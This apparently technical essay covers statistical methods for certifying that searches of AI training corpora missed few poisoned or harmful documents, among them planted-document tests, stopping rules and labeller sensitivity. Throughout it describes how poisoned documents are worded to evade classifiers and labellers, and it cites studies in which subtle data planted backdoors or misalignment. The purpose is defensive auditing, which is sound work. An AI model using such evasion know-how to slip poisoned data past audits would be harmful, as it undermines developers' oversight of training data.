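- Together, the searches found 100 + 80 − 60 = 120.
- About 13 are missing, and recall is about 90%.

The auditor labels only what the searches returned and needs no sample of the excluded pool. Even if the method's assumption holds, the estimate is subject to chance, and a standard normal approximation puts the number of misses between about 3 and 24. Webster and Kemp calculated the exact distribution and confirmed that widely used estimates are often too small. They also found that the right estimate depends on how people conducted the searches, and that the usual formulas had caused substantial errors in some published work.

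The estimate assumes that B's documents are no easier for A to find than the other relevant documents. Suppose the corpus also contains 200 disguised relevant documents that neither search can detect. A still finds 100, B finds 80, and the overlap is 60, so the estimate remains 133. But the true total is 333, so recall is 36% instead of 90%.

The estimate also fails when disguised documents are merely harder to find. In the next example, each search finds 90% of the plain documents and 10% of the disguised ones, and the two searches are independent within each kind.

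| Kind | Relevant | A finds | B finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 1 |
| Disguised | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 81 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 82 |

The formula gives a total of 100 × 100 / 82, or 122. The searches found 118 documents between them, so the auditor would report four misses when there are actually 82. Both searches found the same easy documents, and this large overlap makes them look more thorough than they are. If two searches specialise in different documents, they overlap little and the estimate is too high.

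With more than two searches, the auditor can allow for some of this variation. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) treats document review as the work of a committee whose members search independently. It records how many members found each relevant document, though nobody can observe how many documents were found by none. In its simplest form, Chao's estimator is

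estimated misses = (documents found exactly once)² / (2 × documents found exactly twice)

If 30 documents turn up once and 15 turn up twice, the estimate is 900 / 30 = 30 misses. When some documents are harder to find than others, the formula gives a lower limit on the misses, but a certificate needs an upper limit. An estimate of 30 can indicate that the search is incomplete, but an estimate of zero would not show that it is complete, because the counts exclude documents that no member can detect.

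### Planting documents

An auditor can plant known harmful documents in the corpus instead of looking for rare ones. The auditor does this before the search, without telling the people who build it, and afterwards counts how many of the planted documents were flagged. Planted documents can also test a labeller. The auditor must remove every planted document before anyone trains a model on the corpus.

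The calculation is the same as for a zero-find audit, but applied to relevant documents instead of excluded ones. A search with 95% recall has a 4.8% chance (0.95^59) of finding all of 59 randomly drawn planted documents. If a search finds all 59, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that its recall is at least 95% for documents like the planted ones.

| Recall to certify, at 95% confidence | Plants needed if the search finds all | Plants needed if it may lose one |
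|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The auditor must choose a column before seeing the results. An auditor who planned on 59 items and finds that the search missed one can still report a recall of at least 92%.

These numbers don't depend on the size of the corpus or on how rare the harm is. Suppose the search finds all 299 plants and 750 real harmful documents. If the real documents resemble the plants, a recall of 99% would leave about eight of them in the pool, and the auditor has learned this from 299 plants instead of millions of labels. When the search finds more real documents, the auditor needs more plants to certify that it missed only a few. With 100,000 found, the auditor needs about 1,200 plants to bring the expected misses below 250.

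This method is reliable only if the real documents resemble the plants. A random sample of all relevant items would be ideal, but drawing one requires the labeling that the auditor wanted to avoid. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that items from the flagged set cannot replace this sample. The search has already found those items, so testing it on them would always give a recall of 100%.

In practice, the plants will come from published attacks, earlier incidents or a model that writes new examples, and the certificate covers only that source. If a model writes 10,000 poisoned documents and the auditor plants 59 of them at random, the result applies to those 10,000. Fifty-nine documents written from five templates are much weaker evidence about other templates than 59 independent samples would be. The plants also have to enter as raw web pages or files, because clean text added at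 the end would skip the extraction and deduplication steps, where real documents can be lost.

### Testing altered copies

An attacker may take a known harmful document and reword it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's stress test, which runs altered copies of known documents through the search, can bound two different quantities:

- The average escape rate is the expected share of a document's altered copies that the search misses.
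- The worst-case escape rate is the share of documents for which the search misses at least one copy.

The difference between the average and worst-case escape rates matters because an attacker can choose which copy to publish. Suppose the search misses each copy with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The average escape rate is then 1%, but if the auditor generates 20 copies of each document, at least one copy escapes for 18% of the documents. An attacker who can test copies against a similar filter will publish one that gets through, so the worst-case rate is the better guide to a deliberate attack. That rate rises with the number of copies the attacker can try.

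To bound the average rate, the auditor picks one copy of each document at random, even though a computer can check them all. Each document is then a single hit or miss, for which an exact bound exists. With 300 documents and no escapes, that bound is 1.2%, whereas averaging over all copies and using Hoeffding's inequality would give 7.8%. The worst-case bound uses every copy and is also 1.2% if none escapes. Both bounds hold together with 95% confidence.

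Neither bound covers other ways of rewriting. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that even if a model is built to find paraphrases that fool a filter, the certificate covers only the paraphrases the model generates.

Neither method covers kinds of harmful document that the auditor hasn't thought of, because the auditor can't plant or paraphrase examples of them. If 60% of the relevant documents belong to kinds that the auditor has planted, a recall of 99% on those kinds guarantees an overall recall of only 59%. The auditor doesn't know what share of the relevant documents belongs to the planted kinds, and planting more documents of the same kinds would not reveal it.

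A random sample of the excluded pool covers unknown kinds of relevant documents, as long as the labeller recognises them, so the auditor can combine sampling with plants. Suppose the search finds all of 368 plants, and a random sample of 300,000 excluded documents contains nothing relevant. The auditor can then say, with 95% joint confidence, that recall is at least 99% for documents like the plants and that at most about 12,200 relevant documents of any kind remain in the pool.

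## Deciding when to stop reviewing

The audits described so far fix the flagged set first and sample the rest afterwards. In many legal and medical reviews, a classifier instead ranks the documents, people or models label the top few hundred, and the classifier learns from those labels and ranks the rest again. This continues until somebody decides to stop. The documents read by then form the flagged set, and the unread ones form the excluded pool.

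The stopping rule affects the recall guarantee because reviewers usually decide to stop after looking at their results so far. If they stop as soon as estimated recall looks high enough, the estimate will often be too high.

### Why stopping at the target falls short

In one common rule, the auditor labels a random sample of the corpus before the review starts and hides it from whoever does the ranking. After each batch, the auditor calculates what share of the sample's relevant items the review has found, and stops the review once that share reaches the target.

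Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show what goes wrong with an example in which every document is relevant and the target is 50% recall. Suppose the auditor samples 10 documents and stops when the review reaches the fifth. Ten random points divide a line into 11 gaps of equal average length, so the fifth point lies, on average, 5/11 of the way along. Expected recall is therefore 45.5%. For a sample of *n* documents from a corpus of *N*, it is

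expected recall = 1/2 × *n*/(*n* + 1) × (*N* + 1)/*N*

A sample of 100 would raise the average to 49.5%. With 10 sampled documents, the review ends below 50% recall 62% of the time, even though the shortfall in the average looks small.

This is an example of sequential bias, the error from repeatedly checking an estimate and stopping the first time it is good enough. The estimate jumps when the review reaches a sampled document, then stays level while the true recall catches up. The rule always stops just after a jump, when the estimate is most likely to be too high. Auditors introduce the same bias when they keep repairing a search and drawing new samples until one contains nothing relevant.

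### The quantile rule

Lewis and colleagues' solution is to ask where the sampled items fall in the order of discovery. If the review ran to the end, it would find every relevant item, one after another. Recall reaches 80% at the item four fifths of the way down that list, which statisticians call the 80% quantile. The rule works as follows:

1. Before the review, the auditor labels random documents until the sample contains *r* relevant items, and hides them from whoever does the ranking.
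2. The auditor chooses a number *j*, using only *r*, the recall target and the confidence level.
3. The review continues until it has reached *j* of the *r* sampled items.

The review stops too early only if *j* or more of the sampled items lie in the first 80% of the list. Each sampled item does so with probability 0.8, so the auditor needs the smallest *j* for which

Pr[*j* or more of *r* items fall in the first 80%] ≤ 5%

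With 14 sampled items and *j* = 14, this probability is 0.8^14, or 4.4%. When the review has reached all 14, the auditor can claim at least 80% recall with 95% confidence. Thirteen items would not be enough, because 0.8^13 is 5.5%. With 22 items, the auditor can make the same claim with one still unfound, because the chance that at least 21 of them fall in the first 80% is 4.8%.

The auditor can check progress after every document without weakening the guarantee, because *j* doesn't change. Provided that the ranking doesn't depend on which items are in the sample, it can change at any time, and a poor ranking only makes the review longer.

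Lewis and colleagues also offer a version without a confidence level, which estimates the position of the 80% quantile from the nearest sampled items. It stops at most one sampled item later than the common rule. With 10 sampled items, it stops at the ninth, and recall is then below 80% about 38% of the time.

The Target rule is an earlier special case. In *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2016) proposed sampling 10 relevant items and stopping when the review has found them all. They proved that this gives at least 70% recall with 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues point out that nine items are enough, because 0.7^9 is about 4%, below the 5% allowed, and that using 10 guarantees about 74% recall.

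### Why a larger sample can cost less

The smallest possible sample saves labels at the start but can waste many more later. With 14 sampled items, the review can't stop until it reaches the last of them. Relevant documents are usually far apart near the end of a ranking, so each extra percentage point of recall takes more reading than the one before. The following table uses a recall target of 80% and assumes that 1% of the corpus is relevant.

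| Relevant items sampled | Stop after finding | Average recall at that point | Labels needed to collect the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 1,400 |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | 3,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 88% | 5,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 15,800 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of about 160,000 news articles, using 100 different samples of each size. For one topic, the longest review with a sample of 14 items took 14 times as much work as the longest with a sample of 30. For another, the longest review with 14 items covered almost the entire collection, and the worst case took the least work with a sample of 129.

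The exception was news about Algeria, which made up only 0.24% of the articles. Finding each relevant article for the sample meant labeling about 410 irrelevant ones, while the ranking was so good that the review found every relevant article within 6,400 documents. Overshooting the target could add very little work, so the smallest sample was best. Sampling for a rare harm in an audit takes just as much labeling, but the auditor can't count on such a good ranking.

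### Testing the unread documents

An auditor can also wait until the ranked review seems to have finished, then sample what is left. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, turn this into a test. Suppose the ranked review found *F* relevant documents, and a random sample of the unread ones has added *k* more. If recall is still below the target, the number of relevant documents that were unread when sampling began must have been at least

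*m* = (*F* + *k*) / target − *F* + 1, rounded down

The auditor then checks whether *m* can be ruled out, using the same test as for any excluded pool. The review can stop if less than 5% of samples of this size would contain *k* or fewer of the *m* documents.

Confirming that a review has met its recall target takes many labels when relevant items are rare, because a few misses are enough to put recall below the target. In one dataset, a review had found 45 of 47 relevant papers and left 5,029 unread. To establish 95% recall, the auditor would have to show that fewer than three of the unread papers were relevant, which takes about 3,200 labels if none of the papers labeled is relevant. In another dataset, the auditor had to show that fewer than 13 of 3,369 unread papers were relevant, which takes about 690.

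The guarantee is exact for one test at a sample size chosen in advance. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen repeat the test after every document, which gives the review many chances to stop by luck, and they acknowledge that they haven't formally addressed this. In a million simulated samples under six conditions, the rule stopped too early about 5% of the time, as intended. This result is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the bound holds under other conditions.

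Another version of the test treats the most recently read documents in the ranking as a random sample, so reviewers don't need to draw one. If the ranking works, these documents are at least as likely to be relevant as the unread ones, so the test should tend to stop too late rather than too early. In simulations with a 95% recall target, this version missed the target 0.95% of the time, compared with 3.29% for the version that uses a real random sample.

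The assumption is reasonable for medical abstracts but dangerous for poisoned documents. Suppose a ranking puts 200 crude poisoned documents near the top and 50 disguised ones near the bottom. The reviewers find the 200 and then read a long run of harmless documents. Under the test, that run is evidence that almost nothing is left.

### Looking at the results repeatedly

Confidence sequences, which give a new range for the missed count after every draw, solve the problem of repeated tests. All the ranges in a 95% sequence are true together with a probability of at least 95%, so the auditor can stop at any moment, even because the latest result looks good. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* constructs them in three steps:

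1. Before sampling, the auditor assigns a weight to every possible missed count.
2. After each label, the auditor updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so that counts which predicted the labels well gain weight.
3. A count stays in the range as long as its original weight divided by its current weight is below 20.

For the true count, this ratio starts at 1, and its expected value after the next draw equals its current value. A ratio that behaves this way and can't be negative has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The original weights don't have to be accurate, as long as the auditor fixes them in advance and gives every count some weight. Badly chosen weights make the range wider but not invalid.

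The choice of weights can greatly increase the number of labels needed, though. In the pool of 990 million documents, an auditor who checks a fixed sample of 11.8 million and finds nothing can certify fewer than 250 misses. If the auditor uses a confidence sequence and gives low counts the most weight, so that the weighted average is 50 misses, certifying the same limit takes about 13.9 million labels. Equal weights for every count from zero to 990 million, which the paper suggests for someone with no idea of the true count, would require about 80 million.

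The extra labels let the auditor with the better weights continue if one relevant document turns up. If there are no more finds, the auditor can issue the certificate after about 24 million labels, compared with 18.6 million under a plan that allowed for one find from the start. The pool must stay the same, so the ranked review has to pause while the sampling continues. *Confidence Sequences for Evaluating One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review* (Lewis, Gray and Noel, 2023) applied the method to ranked document reviews.

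### When only 250 items exist

Suppose a corpus of 1 billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones. A random document has a one in 4 million chance of being poisoned, so finding the 14 poisoned documents that the quantile rule requires takes about 56 million labels. At one minute each, that is about 470 years of full-time work. The auditor would then know only that recall is at least 80%, which allows up to 50 poisoned documents to remain.

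The hypergeometric test also requires about this much labeling. If the ranked review has covered 10 million documents and found 200 poisoned ones, recall is below 80% only if at least 51 remain in the other 990 million. Ruling that out takes labeling about 56 million more documents and finding no poisoned ones among them.

A target of 99% recall would allow only two of the 250 poisoned documents to remain. The quantile rule usually requires a sample of 299 poisoned documents, which is more than the corpus contains. An exact calculation for 250 reduces this to 158, but finding that many by random sampling means labelling about 630 million documents. The auditor also doesn't know beforehand how many poisoned documents there are. If there are only 10, an auditor looking for 14 will label the whole corpus.

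Fourteen planted documents could replace the random sample, but the 80% would then apply only to documents like them.

### Rules that extrapolate from the ranking

Other rules try to avoid the extra work of sampling by using the documents already reviewed to predict how many relevant ones remain. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023), in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, fit a declining curve to the rate at which relevant documents appear, then extend it to the end of the ranking. The area under the extended part of the curve is the expected number of misses, and a Poisson distribution gives an upper limit on that number.

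For example, suppose one document in 100 is relevant at the current position, and the rate halves every 1,000 documents. The expected number of missed relevant documents is 0.01 × 1,000 / ln 2, or about 14, and the 95% upper limit is 21. If the review has found 300 relevant documents, estimated recall is at least 300/321, or 93%, and a review with a 90% target would stop.

The limit is correct only if the decline continues as fitted. A separate group of relevant documents that use vocabulary the classifier hasn't learned could sit further down the ranking, and it would not affect the curve until the review reached it.

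Simpler heuristics stop a review without estimating recall. Reviewers may stop after 50 irrelevant documents in a row or, in the knee method, when the rate of finds drops sharply. One rule in legal review is to stop after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant one found. Yang and colleagues trace the 2,399 to the sample size needed to estimate an elusion rate to within two percentage points, a calculation unrelated to how long a ranked review should last.

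In *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) object to rules that stop a review after a set number of consecutive irrelevant documents. Some number would be high enough for any given review, but nobody can know it without knowing where the remaining relevant documents are. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found that 57 of 96 research reviews that excluded records automatically did not state their stopping rule.

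### How the rules perform in tests

*Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 stopping methods in 223 simulated reviews of 81 datasets. The last column gives the share of reviews that stopped before reaching the target of 80% recall.

| Rule | Is the guarantee valid? | Missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile rule | Yes, if the sample is random and hidden from the ranking | 1% |
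| Hypergeometric test on a random sample | Yes, for one planned test | Not tested |
| Hypergeometric test on ranked documents | No proof, and it assumes that unread documents are no likelier to be relevant | 0% |
| Confidence sequence | Yes, at every look, if the draws are random | Not tested |
| Sum of classifier probabilities, with a margin | Only if the probabilities are accurate | 3% |
| Point process | Only if the fitted decline continues | 58% |
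| Total extrapolated from a random sample, without a margin | No | 45% |
| Fixed run of irrelevant documents | No | No target (average recall 34%) |

The ranked hypergeometric test did best, never missing a target at any level. One of its inventors is among the study's authors, who disclose this. The test was also cautious, with an average recall of 98% when the target was 80%. The quantile rule required reading more documents after the target was reached, and Repke and colleagues did not count the work of collecting its sample of relevant records, which they assumed was already available. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam had found that their point process reached the target in most cases. Repke and colleagues observed that rankings often have a stretch without relevant records before a new cluster appears, which causes most rules to stop too early.

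In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) set the stricter standard of finding every relevant study and ran 35,000 simulations on five datasets. Estimating the total number of relevant studies from an initial sample and stopping once that many had been found worked in only 2% of the simulations. The longest run of irrelevant studies between two relevant ones was up to 61% of a dataset, so no rule of stopping after a fixed number of consecutive irrelevant studies was both safe and useful everywhere.

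These results are weak evidence about corpus audits. Repke and colleagues excluded datasets in which fewer than 1% of records were relevant, and the ones they used averaged 3,600 records. Nobody had written the relevant abstracts to escape a classifier. Finding every target under those conditions can't replace a proof when one document in 4 million is relevant and an attacker has tried to put it at the bottom of the ranking.

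Some recent work abandons the recall target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping once there is enough evidence for the decision the review is meant to inform, and *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also weighs the cost of further reading. This makes sense for a medical review, where the estimated effect of a drug may settle long before reviewers have found every trial. A developer looking for documents that could plant a backdoor has no such estimate. The developer can delete the documents already found, so the decision to train depends on how many remain undetected.

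## Errors made by the people and models that label the sample

A random sample can catch documents that an attacker has hidden from the search, because a poisoned document worded to escape every classifier is as likely to be drawn as any other document in the excluded pool. But if the wording also fools the labeller, the auditor counts the document as harmless, and a larger sample only adds more mistakes of the same kind. The sample sizes given so far are valid only if labellers never make this mistake.

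### Dividing the bound by the sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that the labeller recognises a relevant item as relevant. If it is at least *s*, and a share *p* of the pool is relevant, a random document is both relevant and recognised with probability at least *sp* instead of *p*. The rest of the zero-find calculation stays the same, so the result is the old bound divided by *s*:

largest elusion rate = (1 − δ^(1/*n*)) / *s*

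A sample of 300 with no finds normally limits the elusion rate to 0.99%. If the labelers have a sensitivity of 80%, dividing by 0.8 raises the limit to 1.24%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that this division also works when the sample contains finds.

For the pool of 990 million documents, their formula, which assumes independent draws, raises the sample needed to certify fewer than 250 misses from about 11.9 million to 14.8 million. Both figures are slightly lower for draws without replacement, as in this table.

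| Sensitivity | Documents to label, if none is marked relevant | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.8 million | 1.2% |
| 80% | 14.7 million | 1.5% |
| 50% | 23.6 million | 2.4% |
| 10% | 118 million | 12% |
| 2% | 590 million | 60% |
| 1% | More than the whole pool | – |

A moderately careless labeller is therefore acceptable. The last row is different, because even after reading the entire pool, a labeller with 1% sensitivity would have an 8% chance (0.99^250) of recognising none of 250 relevant documents.

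### False alarms

Labellers also mark harmless documents as relevant. These false alarms add to the finds in the sample, which raises the upper limit on the number of missed documents. This can't invalidate the limit, but it can make the limit too high to be useful. If a labeller wrongly marks one harmless document in a million, a sample of 11.8 million will contain about 12 false alarms, and the limit rises from 249 misses to about 1,630.

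False alarms in labelling the flagged set can make a recall bound too high, because they inflate the number of relevant items found. In the earlier example of 100,000 sentences, the auditor labelled 500 of the 30,000 flagged sentences, marked 100 as relevant, and certified a recall of 85.3%. Suppose the flagged set contains only 3,000 relevant sentences, and the labeller also marks one in nine of the 27,000 harmless ones as relevant. The labeller would then mark 6,000 of the 30,000, so the auditor should expect about 100 in a sample of 500. If 853 relevant sentences remain in the excluded pool, true recall is 3,000/3,853, or 78%. Having the same labeller read the whole flagged set would not help. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari say that the recall bound also needs either a known limit on false alarms or labels that somebody has checked.

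If the developer deletes only the flagged documents that labellers confirm, the relevant ones they miss stay in the corpus. Suppose labellers confirm 750 of the flagged documents and have a sensitivity of 80%. They probably marked about 188 other relevant documents as harmless, which uses up most of a limit of 250 before anyone has sampled the excluded pool. Deleting everything the search flagged avoids this problem but removes 1% of the corpus.

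### Mistakes that similar documents share

The correction assumes that the labeller's errors on different documents are independent. Suppose all 250 remaining documents come from one template, and the labeller has an 80% chance of understanding what the template does. A labeller who understands it recognises every copy, and one who doesn't recognises none. Average sensitivity is still 80%, but the labeller now has a 20% chance of finding nothing, however large the sample is. With 14.7 million labels, the chance of a false certificate is about 22% instead of 5%.

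Attackers often reuse templates, and a language model given the same instructions tends to repeat its mistakes, so it may mislabel many documents built from the same template. To remove this risk, the auditor needs either a different labeller or a sensitivity figure that holds for each kind of document separately. A larger sample won't remove it.

### How much people disagree

A sensitivity of 80% may be too optimistic for people when the definition calls for judgement. Legal and retrieval researchers usually measure agreement as overlap:

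overlap = documents that both reviewers mark relevant / documents that at least one marks relevant

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collects figures on the overlap between reviewers' judgments. Overlap between different professional reviewers ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. When a state archivist judged the same documents twice, the overlap between the two sets of judgments ranged from 0.602 to 0.806, depending on the category.

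If two reviewers mark the same number of documents as relevant and their overlap is *J*, each agrees with a share 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of the other's choices. So the professionals confirmed only about 27% to 52% of each other's relevant documents, while the archivist confirmed 75% to 89% of his own.

Two reasonable lawyers can label the same item differently because they understand the request differently, and neither has made an error. When the definition is broad, an auditor who reports 95% confidence should therefore also say whose judgement decides which items meet it.

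### Models as labellers

A sample of 14.7 million documents will usually have to be labelled by a model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in one investigation.

Search researchers have tested model labellers extensively, but the results are less reassuring for an audit than they look. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites evidence that models correlate strongly with trained assessors and generally do better than crowd workers, but describes heavy reliance on them as risky. Many of the favourable results concern rankings of search systems, where the best system usually still ranks first when a model's labels replace human ones. A labeller who misses a third of the relevant documents can produce the right ranking if every system loses about the same share. That error matters in an audit, which depends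 on the absolute number of relevant documents. Agreement on individual documents is weaker. *TRUE* (2025) reports a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.20 to 0.45 between its model labels and human ones, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, measured something closer to sensitivity. Their review of research on the social meaning of gaze had 1,131 abstracts to screen. The review lead screened all of them, four trained assistants split them, and several language models screened the full set in seven separate runs. Full-text reading later confirmed that 316 studies were eligible. The lead had kept 82.9% of these, the assistants 82.3%, and GPT-5.4 82.6%.

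By that measure the model was as good as the people, but only when the researchers submitted the abstracts in files of about 100. When they submitted all 1,131 at once, GPT-5.4 kept 66.8% of the eligible studies, and Gemini 3's share fell from 77.2% to 66.1%. File size may not be the only cause of the drop, which the experiment can't settle, but the results show that an auditor should measure the sensitivity of the exact procedure, including the instructions and batch size, rather than rely on a figure for the model.

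For an audit, the most useful result is which studies the labellers missed together. The last column shows how many joint misses would be expected if the labellers in each pair made errors independently.

| Pair of labellers | Eligible studies both missed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 40 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 21 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 and the assistants | 20 | 10 |
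| GPT-5.4 and the review lead | 9 | 9 |
| The review lead and the assistants | 6 | 10 |

Two runs of GPT-5.4 each missed about 55 studies, and 40 of those were the same in both runs. The runs also disagreed on 94 abstracts. The model's labels therefore varied too much to be predictable, but too many of its errors recurred for repeated runs to correct them.

All the counts of joint misses may be too low. The researchers read a full text only if the lead, the assistants or one of two model runs had kept the abstract, so a study that all four rejected was never counted. The lead was also the only person who judged the full texts, which may favour the lead's own earlier choices.

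### The Redgrave comparison, rescored

The law firm Redgrave tested a conventional review and a generative AI tool called aiR on 45,004 opioid documents. aiR used a language model to label each document according to written instructions. An expert's sample put recall at 64.4% for the conventional review and 87.7% for aiR. Headlines presented this as a win for the newer technology.

Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and found that the two figures measure different tasks. In the conventional review, a document counted as found only if the classifier selected it and a junior reviewer then agreed that it was relevant. For aiR, the model's selection was enough. The junior reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so the conventional review could reach at most about 66% recall, however good its classifier was.

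| Who makes the final decision | Conventional tool | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 64.4% (reviewers) | 87.7% (the tool) |
| Reviewers, for both | 64% | 59.5% |
| The tool, for both | 97.2% | 88% |

Cormack and Grossman conclude that the difference in effectiveness essentially vanishes when both systems are scored the same way. The conventional tool's 97.2% is less impressive because reviewers had by then worked through 34,409 of the 45,004 documents in the order it chose. The expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the margins of error are wide, with a 95% interval of 52% to 75% around the 64.4% figure. Cormack and Grossman also invented two of the rival methods that do well in their paper.

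The expert and the junior reviewers each rejected documents that the other had marked relevant. The expert rejected 61% of the documents the reviewers had marked relevant, so the expert's recall would have been 39% if measured against the reviewers' labels.

### Measuring sensitivity with known positives

An auditor measures a labeller's sensitivity by mixing documents already known to be relevant into the labeller's work, unmarked, and counting how many the labeller recognises. The calculation is the same as for planting documents to test a search, but here the documents go straight to the labeller. Rereading part of the sample can't measure sensitivity because the sample contains too few relevant documents. If 250 remain in the pool, a sample of 14.7 million contains about four of them.

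Suppose the auditor wants to show that sensitivity is at least 80%. If it were lower, the labeller would recognise 89 or more of 100 known positives less than 2.5% of the time, so 89 is a passing score. That leaves the other 2.5% of the permitted error for the sample of the pool, which must then grow from 14.7 million to about 18.1 million. A different split reduces the total labelling, since known positives take so little of it. If the auditor allows the sensitivity test only 0.5%, the passing score rises to 91, but the sample shrinks to about 15.3 million.

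Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use known negatives too, and correct the estimate itself:

true share = (share marked relevant + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the chance that the labeller marks a harmless item as harmless. If a model has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and marks 48% of items as relevant, the true share is (0.48 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 30%. The formula works well when relevant items are common. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the labeller is weak and the denominator is therefore small.

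Rarity is a worse problem in a corpus audit. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, a labeller would mark 0.10002% of a pool that contains 250 relevant documents and 0.1% of a pool that contains none. To tell the two pools apart, the auditor would need to know the false-alarm rate to within about one in five million. The one-sided bound avoids this problem because it requires only a lower limit on the labeller's sensitivity.

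The known positives should also resemble the relevant documents still in the pool, which are the ones the search missed. Suppose that of 1,000 known positives, the search misses 200 and the labeller misses 100, including 80 of the 200 that the search missed. The labeller's sensitivity is then 90% overall but only 60% on the documents the search missed. The gap is likely to be largest when the same model, or a closely related one, did both the searching and the labelling.

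### Harm that no reader can see

Known positives are documents that somebody has already recognised, so testing with them reveals little about documents that look harmless to everyone. For example, in *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model separately on each of 12 false facts about recent events, such as a wrong outcome, using text with nothing harmful in it. The resulting models became misaligned on unrelated questions, and the misalignment was greater when a model still represented the true fact more strongly after training.

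The researchers then screened the data with a safety classifier and with a language model that scored harm. Each flagged between 76% and 99% of overtly bad medical and financial advice. On the false-fact datasets, the classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples and the language model at most 1.2%. An auditor who measured a sensitivity of 76% on the bad advice and applied it to the false facts would set the limit on missed documents about 35 times too low.

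False statements would be a poor target for labellers because the web is full of them and falsehood alone did not determine the damage. Of the 12 false facts tested, 11 caused less misalignment when the training text described a coherent world in which the fact was true than when the text came from a model instructed to assert it. A detector based on the model's internal activations reacted about equally to both versions.

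Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. A labeller who reads number lists one at a time has practically zero sensitivity to those that cause subliminal learning.

### Second labellers, adjudication and test training

A second labeller raises sensitivity if the auditor counts a document as relevant when either labeller marks it. Two labellers with 80% sensitivity each and independent errors would together reach 96%. The sample could then shrink from 14.7 million to 12.3 million documents, but each document would need two labels, for a total of 24.6 million. If errors are independent, enlarging the sample and keeping one labeller therefore takes fewer labels than adding a second labeller.

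A second labeller may recognise a template that the first doesn't understand, but only if the two have different blind spots. In Figalová and colleagues' screening study, running GPT-5.4 twice raised recall from about 83% to 87%, while the lead and the assistants together reached 98%. Pairing two different models may help less than expected. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Fröbe and colleagues which found, according to its title, that model assessors "agree with one another more than with human assessors". If both labellers miss a document, the error can't be detected from their labels.

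Adjudication, in which a more expert reader decides the doubtful cases, is the practical way to handle false alarms. If a model wrongly flags 1% of a sample of 14.7 million documents, an expert can check those 147,000 in about 15 months of full-time work. However, adjudication can't recover relevant documents that the model passed as harmless, because the expert never sees them, and the expert will also reject some real finds. If the model recognises 80% of relevant documents and the expert confirms 90% of those, the whole procedure has a sensitivity of 72%, and the sample has to grow to 16.4 million.

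When readers can't see the harm in a document, the auditor can train a small model on the sampled documents and test how it behaves. A random sample preserves the share of each kind of document, so this test may reveal a harm that depends on shares, such as a bad trait that 5% of the corpus slightly encourages. But the sample contains fewer documents of each kind, so the test can miss a harm that depends on their number. If 250 poisoned documents in the pool are enough to plant a backdoor, the sample will contain about four, and the small model will almost certainly behave normally.

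Training only on the suspicious documents doesn't solve this either. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 number lists that a model had written for a user called Michael while instructed to answer in German. The trained model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. An auditor who tested only the 5,000 lists would therefore have cleared them, and testing the full mixture would have revealed nothing unless the auditor tried that name.

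The result also depends on the test model. With 100,000 of the German-instructed lists and no ordinary ones, Qwen3-8B answered in German at most 4% of the time, while Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from another developer, reached 74% in one run.

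## How courts check that a document review missed little

Courts have long had to judge searches whose misses nobody can see. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that the other side's requests cover. Lawyers call these documents responsive, and they are the relevant items of a legal review. The side that receives them can't look through what its opponent withheld. The duty extends only to what is proportional to the needs of the case, so a party has to search reasonably, not perfectly. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, point out that the federal rules don't address how successful a search must be, and that courts have seldom given a general answer. (Three of the five work for Relativity, which sells review software.)

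### What lawyers believed they had found

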